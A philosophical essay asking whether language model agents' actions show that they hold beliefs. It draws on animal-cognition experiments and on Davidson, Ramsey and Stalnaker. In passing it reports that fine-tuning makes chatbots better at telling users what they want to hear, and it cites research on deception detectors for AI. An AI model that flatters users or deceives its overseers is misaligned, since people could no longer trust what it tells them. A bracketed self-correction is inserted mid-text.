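# Whether what language model agents do is evidence that they have beliefs

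## Belief, action and language model agents

A belief is a state in which a creature or system takes the world to be a certain way, and which guides its actions together with what it wants. People usually learn what other people believe by talking with them. Animals do not talk, so people have to judge what they believe from how they act. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a long time only produced text. Developers now also run them as agents, which search the web, edit files, run programs and respond to the results. This raises the question of whether an agent's actions are evidence that it has beliefs, as an animal's actions can be.

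Suppose a dog watches its owner bury a bone under a hedge. An hour later the owner opens the back door, and the dog goes to the hedge and digs. Now suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a program. The agent opens the file that should contain a certain function, doesn't find it, drops its plan to edit that file, and searches the rest of the project. It is natural to say that the dog thinks the bone is under the hedge, and that the agent thought the function was in the file and no longer does. Many people object to the second description, but few object to the first. According to *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals*, we explain animals' behavior this way all the time, although the nature of the states we attribute to them remains unclear.

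Some philosophers have doubted that even dogs have beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) retells Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. Donald Davidson denied that this dog believes the cat is in the oak. He argued that we cannot tell whether the dog thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in the yard or as the one that smells best, and that nothing can have a belief about trees without many other beliefs about them. He also held that a believer needs the concept of belief, which it can get only through language. The argument has convinced few philosophers. Human beliefs raise the same problem of description, and careful experiments can narrow down how an animal sorts the things around it, which may be as simple as thinking of the cat as something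 to chase.

### What behaviour shows

If behaviour can be evidence of belief, it is always evidence of belief and desire together. A dog at a hedge may want a bone and think it is there, or it may want to lie in cool earth and have no view about the bone. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) uses the word "triangular" for the guiding idea that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants. Its behaviour therefore shows what it thinks only to someone who knows what it wants, and vice versa.

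This threatens to make it too easy to credit something with a belief. In Bennett's example, an animal gives a piercing scream, and one could say that it wanted to eat an eagle and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. With enough freedom to adjust the supposed desire, any belief fits any behaviour. Bennett sees two limits on this freedom. An animal's beliefs have to connect with its surroundings through what it can sense. Its desires stay fairly constant, apart from changes whose causes an observer can trace, such as a large meal, so a desire that explains today's behaviour has to fit tomorrow's as well.

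Both limits carry over to language model agents, with some differences. An observer can often read every word that reached the agent, which is far more than anyone knows about what a dog has smelled. Desires are harder to identify, because an agent's task comes from whoever wrote its instructions and may change completely from one session to the next. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the patient. Either could produce the same behaviour, but a developer who wants to correct it needs to know which explanation is right.

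Bennett adds that behaviour is most directly tied to beliefs about means to ends. The dog's digging shows first that it believes digging there is a way to get the bone. We credit it with believing that the bone is under the hedge because that would explain its belief about digging. Likewise, the coding agent's move from editing to searching would be evidence first of a belief about which step would advance the repair, and only through that of a belief about where the function is.

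### Three accounts of belief

Bennett left open whether attributing a belief describes an inner state, for which behaviour is only evidence, or is a compact way of describing the behaviour itself. Bennett imagines discovering that an animal's impressive behaviour comes from thousands of separate mechanisms, each handling one kind of input, with no single one responsible for the whole pattern. Would we still say that the animal believes what it seemed to believe? Bennett was sometimes inclined to answer "Why not?" Philosophers who disagree about this case tend to hold different accounts of belief.

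Representationalists hold that a believer has a stored representation with the right causal role. When a dog digs for a bone under a hedge, for example, something in its brain represents the bone as being there and, together with the dog's appetite, causes the digging. Jerry Fodor required that such states be capable of truth or falsity, have causal powers, and interact roughly as everyday psychology says beliefs and desires do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some language model agents meet these conditions. Their main example is a group of agents from 2023 in a simulated town called Smallville. The software around the language model kept a file of English sentences for each agent, recording what it had observed and what it wanted, and passed the relevant sentences to the model when the agent needed to plan. The sentences are true or false, and they affect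 what the agent does.

A written record doesn't seem to be a belief just because it affects later behaviour. A diary affects what the diarist does tomorrow, but most people would look for the belief in the diarist. In an agent, the corresponding place to look is the language model's activations, the temporary patterns of numbers it computes as it processes a text. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think the evidence that activations represent the world is quite strong, but they are less sure that those representations guide behaviour steadily enough to count as beliefs.

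Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of tendencies. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to take an umbrella, to say "yes" when asked whether it is raining, and to feel surprise on stepping out into sunshine. Versions of the account differ over how much of this pattern is essential. Robert Stalnaker defined believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that thing, and one's other beliefs, were true. Eric Schwitzgebel also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his account, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, an agent that acted and reasoned like a believer but felt nothing would be a borderline case of a believer.

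Interpretationists, among them Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has beliefs if the best way to explain and predict its behaviour is to credit it with beliefs and desires and assume that it acts rationally on them. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. For example, a dog that wants a bone and digs at the hedge believes that a bone is there, since digging there would not otherwise get it one. Dennett also requires that the explanation do better than a purely physical one, which rules out a thermometer, since its construction already explains everything it does. An interpretationist can hold that these beliefs are real rather than a useful fiction, on the grounds that the best theory of the behaviour includes them.

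How much an agent's actions can establish depends on which account of belief is right. If belief is a pattern in behaviour, or whatever best explains that pattern, then a rich enough record of sensible action leaves little doubt that the agent has beliefs. A representationalist will treat the same record as a clue, which examining the system's internals could still overturn. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that nearly all the leading theories allow for agents with beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, writing after coding agents had become far more capable, nevertheless call the data inconclusive. Their caution seems right to me, because showing that a theory permits such beliefs is easier than showing that a particular agent has them.

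[Correction to the sentence just above, which I garbled: it should read "The caution seems right, since it is easier to show that a theory permits such beliefs than to show that a particular agent has them."]

### Degrees of belief

The strength of a belief, called a credence or degree of belief, is how likely the believer thinks it is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed "thought logs" that would record an AI system's attitudes over time. A simplified entry reproduced by The Decoder contains the goal of winning a chess game, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the move.

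Degrees of belief make Bennett's triangle exact. Suppose that treating a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm and leaving a sick patient untreated does L units. If a doctor believes to degree p that the patient is sick, the expected harm is 1 − p from treating and p × L from not treating. Treating is better whenever p is greater than 1/(1 + L), so the doctor should treat at any p above 0.1 if L is 9, but only above 0.5 if L is 1. Someone who sees the doctor treat the patient but does not know L learns very little about p.

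Researchers have three main ways to get a degree of belief from a language model. The simplest is to ask the model to state a probability. Yamin and colleagues do this in their medical tasks, but warn that the stated probability may have no connection to anything else the model outputs.

Economists who study people reduce a similar worry by paying for accuracy. Suppose a person states a probability q and loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. If their degree of belief is p, their expected loss is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p, so they do best by reporting their belief honestly. Payment schemes with this property are called proper scoring rules. They assume that people want the money, and nobody knows what would give a model a similar incentive. Jessica Hullman (2026) makes this point in a satirical dialogue, *A decision theorist walks into a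 seminar*, where a speaker doubts that a model would react to a scoring rule in its prompt. The speaker adds that people's reported beliefs do not always explain their decisions either.

A second method uses the probability that a language model assigns, at each step, to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A researcher asks a yes-or-no question and reads off the probabilities of the two answers. If "yes" gets 0.6 and "no" gets 0.2, then "yes" has 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, of the probability given to the two answers. The third method, repeated sampling, is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Fourteen "yes" answers out of twenty give an estimate of 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.1. Sampling works without access to the token probabilities, and it also suits models that write out reasoning before they answer.

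Neither number is necessarily a degree of belief. Someone who thinks rain is 70% likely and has to answer yes or no will be right most often by saying "yes" every time. A model that behaved this way would score close to 1 on both methods, even though its stated probability might correctly be 0.7.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model agent is a language model run in a loop, where its outputs trigger operations and the results return to it as text. In outline, each turn of the coding agent's loop starts with ordinary software assembling a text that contains the programmer's request, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model continues this text token by token. Its continuation includes a tool call, which is an output that the software carries out as an operation. In this case, the call is a request to open a particular file. The software opens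 the file and adds the contents to the record, and the model runs again on the longer text. Since the function is not in the file, an edit is no longer the likely continuation, and the model produces a call to the search tool. The loop usually ends when the model gives an answer with no tool call.

The model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed while the agent works. This might be an obstacle to belief if, as Grace Helton has argued, a genuine belief is one that its holder can change in response to strong evidence against it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the activations do change as new text arrives, so an agent could revise a belief within a session even though the weights stay the same. The missing function is an example of evidence that could prompt such a revision.

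Agents have become much more capable since Smallville, where one agent with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party invited the other residents. Goldstein and Levinstein report that by 2026 coding agents could break a large objective into smaller ones, write and debug code across several files, run tests, and try again when a plan failed. They often write out a plan and then follow it.

### Why talk alone was distrusted

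Before agents, the case for belief in language models rested on the text the models produced, and many researchers gave that little weight, mainly because of how the models are trained. In the first phase of training, developers give the model the openings of passages from a huge body of existing text and adjust its weights to make the words that came next more probable. This rewards plausible continuations, whether or not they are true. Since people with beliefs wrote most of the text, a good continuation will sound like someone with beliefs.

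One version of this suspicion compares language models to photocopiers or printing presses, which pass on information without having views about it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show that the comparison can hold even though models write new sentences, because new text may inherit its meaning from the human text it derives from. They think the comparison is harder to defend when a model seems to use a name to refer to something new.

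Later training adds a different problem. Developers fine-tune chatbots on ratings of their answers, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) says this makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear." Models' answers also change with the wording of a question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that model beliefs depend far more on context than those of animals or people, and warns that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

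Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text about it, since a model that had learned some physics would be better at continuing a physics textbook. On instability, they suggest that each conversation might be a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a model's statements might not match its beliefs. On the second suggestion, a model could still have beliefs, but its statements would not be a reliable guide to them.

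Bennett had a more general reason for leaving language out. Bennett argued that we can recognise a noise as speech only because we can learn something about what the speaker thinks and wants without relying on speech. If so, we have to interpret action before we can interpret speech. Language model agents act, so their statements can be checked against their actions. But a tool call is also text from a model trained on human writing, so part of the suspicion about talk applies to it too. This difficulty is known as the gaming problem. Animal researchers have long faced a related worry, that a mere habit can look like a belief, and have developed tests to distinguish them.

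## What animal behaviour must show before it counts as evidence of belief

A hungry rat presses a lever and gets a food pellet. After a few sessions it presses steadily. It may want food and believe that pressing the lever will bring some. Or the pellets may have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses whenever it sees the lever, whatever the result. Psychologists call this second kind of behaviour a habit. Someone who only watches the rat can't tell which explanation is right.

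In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that the action depends on a belief that it causes a certain outcome, working together with a desire for that outcome. They restated this view in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Such beliefs about means to ends are the kind that Bennett thought behaviour shows most directly. If a rat presses a lever because of such a belief and desire, removing either one should stop the pressing. The evidence is therefore what the animal would do if its circumstances were different in a particular way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, observers of wild animals often cannot vary the surroundings systematically enough to find this out.

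### Removing the desire

Adams and Dickinson (1981) had already devised a test for the desire, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food, and also gave them a second type whether or not they pressed. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. The earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, according to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005). When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. This procedure, called outcome devaluation, makes a reward worthless after training and then checks whether the animal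 still works for it.

The conclusion depends on the lever producing no food in the final test. If pellets had kept arriving, each press would have brought the rat something it now disliked, and that alone could have weakened a habit. Without pellets, the rat could not learn during the test that pressing now had a bad result. For the aversion to reduce its pressing, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately: that the lever brought these pellets, and that these pellets were now unpleasant. A habit does not include information about which food the pressing brought, so a later aversion to that food should not weaken it. The control group rules out a simpler explanation, that illness had made the rats sluggish, because those rats had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong.

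Rats do not always pass the devaluation test. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe how rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing for it after extensive training. The same movement by the same rat can therefore be goal-directed at first and a habit some weeks later. Passing the test is evidence about a particular action at a particular stage of training, and doesn't show that everything the animal does rests on beliefs. An animal that fails may still have beliefs.

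The amount of practice is also a poor substitute for running the test, at least in people. de Wit and colleagues tried five times to turn people's actions into habits through long training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists, some over 6 training trials and others over 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, which made pressing the matching pedal pointless. The students with longer training were no more inclined than the others to keep pressing it.

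Failures can also mislead in another way. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of a researcher who makes rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. If the rats keep working for it as before, the researcher may conclude that they act out of habit. But Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that the switch to thirst does change what rats do if they have already consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found the same pattern with hunger in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*. Rats less hungry than in training did not detectably press the lever less unless they had previously eaten the pellets in that less hungry state.

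This is probably because rats have to learn what a food is worth to them in a given state by consuming it in that state. A rat that has never tasted the sugar solution while thirsty still acts on the value the solution had for it before. The experimenter tried to change the rat's desire and failed, so the unchanged behaviour is not evidence for or against the rat having a belief.

Illness raises a similar complication. In several experiments, Balleine and Dickinson found that a single bout of illness reduced lever pressing for sugar only if the rats tasted the sugar again before the test, but Robert Rescorla found a reduction without a second taste. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the result depended on how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sugar. The rats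 then received lithium chloride to make them ill, half of them immediately and half six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without reward the next day, the rats treated immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats performed the first action less after tasting the sugar again.

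Balleine and colleagues take this as evidence that the value the rat has learned from experience controls the earlier action, while a more direct association between cues and food influences the later one. If they are right, a drop in the last action before the food is weaker evidence of belief and desire than a drop in an earlier action.

### Removing the belief

An experimenter can test whether an animal believes its action brings food by changing what the action brings about. The mildest change is to deliver the food whether or not the animal acts, which gives an animal with that belief less reason to act. *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement* (Epstein, 1980) reports that pigeons pecked less when food came regardless of pecking. When the food then stopped altogether, they returned to nearly 200 pecks a minute before slowing down again. Epstein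 concluded that free food lowers the rate of pecking without removing the tendency to peck in other conditions. The result is hard to interpret because a bird would behave this way if it thought pecking might work again, but also if free food had temporarily suppressed an old habit.

An omission schedule is a harsher change that gives a clearer result. Performing the action cancels the food, so the animal gets food only by not performing it. An animal that acts because it believes the action brings food should learn to stop.

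Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, placed 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Whenever a chick moved, a tracking device moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved half as far as the chick for the 20 control chicks, and twice as far as the chick for the other 20.

Suppose a chick starts at distance d from the cup and walks x towards it. For a control chick, the gap shrinks to d − x/2, so it reaches the cup after walking 2d. For a chick in the other group, the cup retreats by 2x and the gap grows to d + x. If that chick walks away instead, the cup follows at twice its speed and the gap shrinks to d − x. It therefore reaches the cup after walking d in the wrong direction, which was only 7.6 centimetres from the easiest starting position.

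The chicks had ten trials of up to a minute each day for ten days. For half the chicks in each group, everything they could see moved with the cup, and for the rest only the cup moved. The control chicks reached the food on 94% of trials in the first arrangement and 99% in the second. The chicks that had to walk away succeeded on only 22% and 35%, and mostly chased the cup down the runway. When Hershberger turned off the tracking device at the end, all groups reached the food on at least 96% of trials, so the chicks that had failed could walk to a cup and still wanted the food.

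One chick did much better than the rest of its group. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped until it saw a piece of glitter tape that hung above the cup. Then it lowered its head and ate. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. But whenever it lowered its head too early or too late, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did. Hershberger thought it had learned a routine for ignoring the cup and had not changed how it approached a cup it could see.

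Hershberger wanted to show that a chick chooses what to approach, while its legs respond automatically to what it sees. He was not testing for belief, but his results are a problem for the claim that a chick walks to food because it believes that walking towards food will get it. After ten days, the chicks had plenty of evidence that this was false, though they were very young and had spent most of their lives in the dark. Hershberger also cites earlier reports of similar runaway behaviour in people, although these involved reflexes. Nobody concludes from those reports that people lack beliefs, and the chicks' failure is likewise evidence about how they approach food, not about everything they do.

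Heyes and Dickinson describe even stranger behaviour in a pigeon on an omission schedule. A small visual signal had reliably come before food, and the pigeon had come to peck at it, as pigeons do. The experimenters then arranged that pecking would cancel the food. At first the pigeon pecked on every trial and got nothing. Because food no longer followed the signal, the signal lost its attraction and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the signal again and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through two full cycles in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson report that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

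If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, the meals it received while not pecking should have counted against that belief. Instead, they restored the pecking. An association between the signal and food explains why the pecking stopped, and also why it returned when it did, which a belief about the effect of pecking does not explain.

### The dispute with Allen and Bekoff

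The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised Heyes and Dickinson's 1990 argument, and Heyes and Dickinson replied in the same issue of the journal *Mind & Language*. Allen and Bekoff pointed out that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has a certain belief. Predicting behaviour from a belief requires assumptions about the animal's other beliefs and desires, and when a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and had used the thirsty rats to make much the same point in 1990. They valued their tests as practical guides rather than proofs.

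They also thought that researchers could be too cautious. People naturally explain behaviour by belief and desire, even when a sunflower turns towards the light. If no result could count against such an explanation, we would have no grounds for accepting it for dogs and rejecting it for sunflowers. This is a good reply to the general objection, because several experiments together can make one answer much more likely even if no single experiment can decide the question.

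Allen and Bekoff also explained the omission results by arguing that an action can be worth repeating even if it works only some of the time. Chicks that got food on about 30% of trials might therefore reasonably have gone on believing that approaching the cup works. Heyes and Dickinson replied by citing the pigeon, whose pecking returned because of the food it got by not pecking. The layout of Hershberger's runway suggests a more direct answer for the chicks. Walking towards the cup always widened the gap, so a chick that reached the cup had done so by moving away from it, and its success was evidence against the belief that approaching works.

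The deepest disagreement was about evolution. Allen and Bekoff thought that the tests neglected animals' natural lives. Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain in *Cognitive Ethology* that ethologists, who study how behaviour evolved, prefer conditions close to those in which natural selection shaped it. Heyes and Dickinson answered that such conditions are the wrong place to look for the difference between belief and mechanism. Natural selection tends to produce animals that behave sensibly in their normal surroundings, whether or not they have beliefs about the results of their actions. Animals with such beliefs behave differently from animals without them only when the usual connection between action and result no longer holds. Training could likewise make language model agents behave sensibly on familiar tasks whether or not they have beliefs.

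When a predator comes near its nest, the piping plover, a small shorebird, drags a wing as if it were broken, leads the predator away, and then flies off. Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, reports that plovers do this whether or not there are eggs or young in the nest, which casts doubt on the impression that the bird means to deceive. Observers could learn this only by also watching plovers whose nests were empty.

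### Morgan's Canon

Researchers often have observations that fit several explanations but no experiment yet to separate them. In 1892 the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule for such cases. The rule, now known as Morgan's Canon, forbids explaining an action by a "higher" mental ability if a "lower" one can reasonably explain it. For example, George Romanes had credited dogs with a general idea of things that are good to eat. Morgan replied that a dog need only recognise particular things as good to eat.

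Later psychologists, including B. F. Skinner, took Morgan's Canon as a reason to leave animals' mental states out of their explanations. Curry argues that they misread it. Morgan assumed that researchers would begin by imagining what they would think in the animal's place, and he wanted them to consider alternatives before accepting that answer. He also allowed explanations that credit an animal with a higher mental ability when there was independent evidence that the animal had that ability.

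Critics object that Morgan's Canon guards against only one kind of mistake. Elliott Sober warned that if animals are like us in some respect, the Canon may lead us to miss it. Jerry Fodor asked why nobody adopts the opposite rule, which would forbid the lower explanation whenever a higher one is available. Curry answers that people tend to err towards the higher explanation. They readily see purposes even in triangles moving around a screen, so they need more help resisting such explanations than thinking of them.

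That is a good reason to look for a simpler explanation, but not to assume that it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about null hypotheses. In a statistical test, researchers have to reject the null hypothesis that there is no effect before they can claim to have found one. Some give learning by association the same privileged position, but nothing in the statistics justifies this. Outcome devaluation avoids the problem because the simpler explanation, habit, predicts different behaviour from the belief explanation. Moderately trained rats press less for a devalued food, contrary to what the habit explanation predicts.

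### Beliefs that serve many actions

Heyes and Dickinson's tests concern one action and its outcome. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, look instead at how many different actions the same information can support. Someone who believes the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay home to avoid skin cancer. By contrast, an ant that smells oleic acid on a dead nestmate carries the body out of the nest, and the smell is enough to predict what the ant will do. Plovers are only slightly more flexible. They can learn which people are harmless, but this affects only the timing of their broken-wing display and doesn't give them any new ways to respond to a predator.

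Starzak and Newen propose three criteria for belief. The animal's information must be separate enough from its desires to combine with different desires and with other information. The information must also be structured enough for the animal to represent one object as having several properties, and the same property as belonging to several objects. Finally, the animal must be able to sort new information and revise what it has stored when the evidence changes.

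Starzak and Newen's main example is a rat in a maze with eight arms. The rat learns that if it finds ordinary food in one arm in the morning, it can expect chocolate in another at midday. They argue that the rat combines information about food, place and time, and can reorganise it when the arrangement changes. This is good evidence of flexible learning. Heyes and Dickinson's approach suggests also testing whether the rat would stop visiting the second arm if chocolate had made it ill.

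On this account, belief comes in degrees. Vervet monkeys' information about each kind of predator is closely tied to a particular way of escaping, whereas they use information about social relationships in many ways. Their social information is therefore more like a belief than their information about predators. Starzak and Newen accept that this leaves no sharp line between having beliefs and lacking them, and regard that as an advantage.

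*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), a conference abstract, also leaves the boundary vague, but sets a different standard, with two criteria. The first is that some of the animal's representations have a language-like structure. Possible evidence of this includes logical inference, which researchers have studied in parrots, chimpanzees and baboons. The second is that the animal forms, stores and updates those representations much as people do. People often adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already done, such as by valuing something more because they worked hard for it, and there are reports of similar effects in other species.

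The first criterion is harder to defend as a requirement. Starzak and Newen leave room for beliefs that work more like maps or pictures, and an animal guided by a mental map could pass every test described so far. The second criterion risks excluding creatures that take the world to be a certain way but revise their views by different rules from ours. The abstract's justification for accepting this risk is that human belief is the kind we understand best, and so the natural place to start.

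Allen doubts that researchers need to settle on a definition first. In *Intentionality* (2001), he points out that chemists investigated gold long before they knew its atomic structure, and revised their idea of it as they learned more. He thinks it is worth investigating whether an animal can treat its own perceptions as misleading. He describes male vervet monkeys that were less aggressive towards an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass. When she was behind a one-way mirror, she could see them but they could not see her, and she was later aggressive towards them if they had misbehaved. After a few such experiences, the males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but if it holds up, it suggests that the monkeys could tell the difference between seeming to be unobserved and being unobserved.

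### What flexible action means

Behaviour can be varied and successful without being flexible in the sense that supports a belief. The experiments and proposals above suggest that flexible action should have these features:

- The animal acts less when the outcome loses its value to it, before it has tried the action again and met the worthless outcome.
- It changes what it does when the action stops producing the outcome, and success with the new behaviour does not bring the old behaviour back.
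- It uses the same information for different goals, including in actions it has not performed before.
- It revises that information in the light of new evidence.
- It does these things in unfamiliar conditions, where neither evolution nor earlier training has supplied a ready-made response.

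## Whether language without action can be enough for belief

A rat has no language but can pass an outcome devaluation test. A language model that only produces text can write at length about levers and sugar pellets but can't press a lever. Donald Davidson argued that belief requires language, which would mean that rats have no beliefs. Frank Ramsey and Robert Stalnaker connected belief with action, which seems to count against the text-only model having beliefs.

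### Davidson's argument that belief needs language

Davidson developed his argument in two essays, "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982). The philosopher Adina Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, breaks it down into three premises, which in simpler words are:

- A creature that has thoughts of any kind, including hopes and fears, has beliefs.
- A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
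- A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

If all three premises are true, a creature without language has no thoughts. Few dispute the premise that thoughts require beliefs. Someone who fears that the cat has gone up the oak must believe many things about cats and trees, or the fear would not be about them.

Davidson used surprise to argue that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find nothing. Davidson thought that to be surprised, you must change your belief and also recognise that the earlier one was false, which is a belief about a belief. He held that nothing could have beliefs without being capable of this kind of surprise.

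Peter Carruthers has a simpler account of surprise, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* describes. When you believe there is a coin in your pocket and find that there isn't, a mechanism in your head detects the conflict. It makes you more alert, widens your eyes and turns your attention to the empty pocket. Being surprised is noticing these changes. The mechanism responds to what you believe without needing to represent that you believe it. If Carruthers is right, a dog can be surprised to find no bone under the hedge without having any thoughts about its own beliefs.

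Davidson's case for the last premise, that the concept of belief requires language, is more speculative. Anyone who has the concept of belief understands that beliefs can be false, and so has the idea of a world that is a certain way whatever anyone thinks. Davidson doubted that a solitary creature could acquire this idea. He compared such a creature to someone bolted to the ground, who can tell an object's direction but not its distance. Someone who can move can work out the distance by sighting the object from a second place as well. Davidson thought that two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it gain an idea of objective truth in a similar way, which he called triangulation. He admitted that he did not know how to show that this was the only way to get the idea.

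Roskies objects that two creatures can respond to an object and to each other without speaking, so it isn't clear why triangulation needs language. She adds that a creature can't learn from its partner's reactions that there is an outside world unless it already sees the partner as part of that world.

Roskies also cites experiments as evidence against Davidson. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then added a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar reactions in other primates. If these reactions are surprise, and surprise shows that a creature has the concept of belief, then infants and monkeys have that concept without language.

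Davidson could reply that the infants were merely startled, since he distinguished being startled from being surprised. But the infants apparently expected two toys and reacted when they saw one. If they did so without the concept of belief, it is harder to insist that believing something requires that concept.

A stricter test of whether children have the concept of belief is whether they understand that someone else can have a false belief. Psychologists disagree about when children first pass this test, but Davidson's argument fails on either view. Many think children first pass at about four. Yet children of two and three already tell people what they want and think, so they seem to have beliefs before they have the concept in this strict sense. Other psychologists think infants pass versions of the test that don't depend on speech, in which case the concept doesn't require language.

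Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, agree that there is little reason to think belief needs language. But they reject the argument that because human minds evolved gradually, other animals must have beliefs in some form. A genetic mutation could in principle have produced a mental ability with no forerunner in other species. They conclude that only research on animals can settle the matter.

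Davidson accepted that we successfully explain what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs, and that we have no better method in practice, but he thought this proved little. Someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile's left turn by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane and thought turning left would help. The missile actually turns as it does because its designers had the relevant beliefs and desires. Davidson conceded that many animals are far more like people than missiles are, because they can do many more things. Diana Couto argues in a more recent paper that Davidson was not saying animals are mindless machines.

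### Belief as a guide to action

In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it avoids them because of those experiences. Ramsey suggested that such a belief is a set of actions that are useful if and only if a certain condition holds. Avoiding the caterpillar is useful if it is poisonous and wastes a meal if it isn't, so the chicken believes that it is poisonous. This account explains what the chicken believes, and when the belief is true, without assuming that the chicken has language. Ramsey then turned to beliefs that people express in words, so he was not claiming that every belief must show in action.

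Whether an action is useful depends on what the creature wants. A chicken that has eaten its fill loses nothing by ignoring a harmless caterpillar, so its avoidance is weak evidence of what it believes. José Bermúdez includes desires in his account of animal belief, which is a form of success semantics. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, success semantics holds that true beliefs lead creatures to behave in ways that will satisfy their desires.

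Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) defines belief and desire in terms of each other. He contrasts a linguistic picture of thought, which treats believing as something like accepting an inner sentence, with his own pragmatic picture, on which beliefs and desires are mainly what explain a rational agent's actions. He defines believing something as being ready to do what would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, and, in the passage that Goldstein and Levinstein quote, wanting something as being ready to do what would bring it about if one's beliefs were true.

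Because belief and desire are each defined in terms of the other, behaviour alone cannot determine what a creature believes or wants. A walker who turns left at a fork may want to reach the village and think it is to the left, or may want to reach the lake and think the lake is to the left. Bennett raised this problem about the eagle and the scream. Stalnaker's solution was to add a requirement about causes. Under favourable conditions, a creature has a belief because the world is as the belief represents it. If the walker has just read a sign saying the village is to the left, we have grounds for choosing the first explanation. On this account, a belief must be connected to its causes as well as its effects.

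Action may be essential to belief because representation alone isn't enough. You can imagine that it is raining, or suppose it for the sake of argument, without believing it, though all three states represent rain. The difference seems to be that the belief makes you take an umbrella if you want to stay dry, while merely imagining rain does not. If that is what makes a state a belief, a system whose states never guide action has no beliefs, however much it represents.

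Dispositionalists count what a believer says and feels as well as what they do. A belief that it is raining also leads to further conclusions, such as that the washing on the line is wet. Those effects might be enough to distinguish belief from imagination in a creature that never acts.

### Believers who cannot act

Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* describes imaginary creatures called the Weather Watchers, who are intelligent, rooted to the ground, and deeply interested in the local weather. They think about whether it will rain and hope for sunshine, but they cannot act and are not disposed to behave in any way. If such creatures are possible, beliefs and desires cannot simply be dispositions to behave.

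A fully paralysed person may look like the same kind of case. A woman who has lost all movement in an accident still believes that she has a sister. Someone who thinks that action is essential to belief can easily explain this, because a disposition can exist even when something prevents it from showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it doesn't break when it falls. Similarly, the woman would phone her sister if the paralysis lifted. She can also do things in her head, such as trying to remember a phone number.

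This explanation works less well for the Weather Watchers. The woman's injury cut her off from muscles she had learned to use. The Weather Watchers never had muscles, so nothing about them determines which movements their hope for sunshine would cause if they had any. We could say that they would act sensibly if someone gave them bodies and taught them to use those bodies, but that comes close to describing different creatures.

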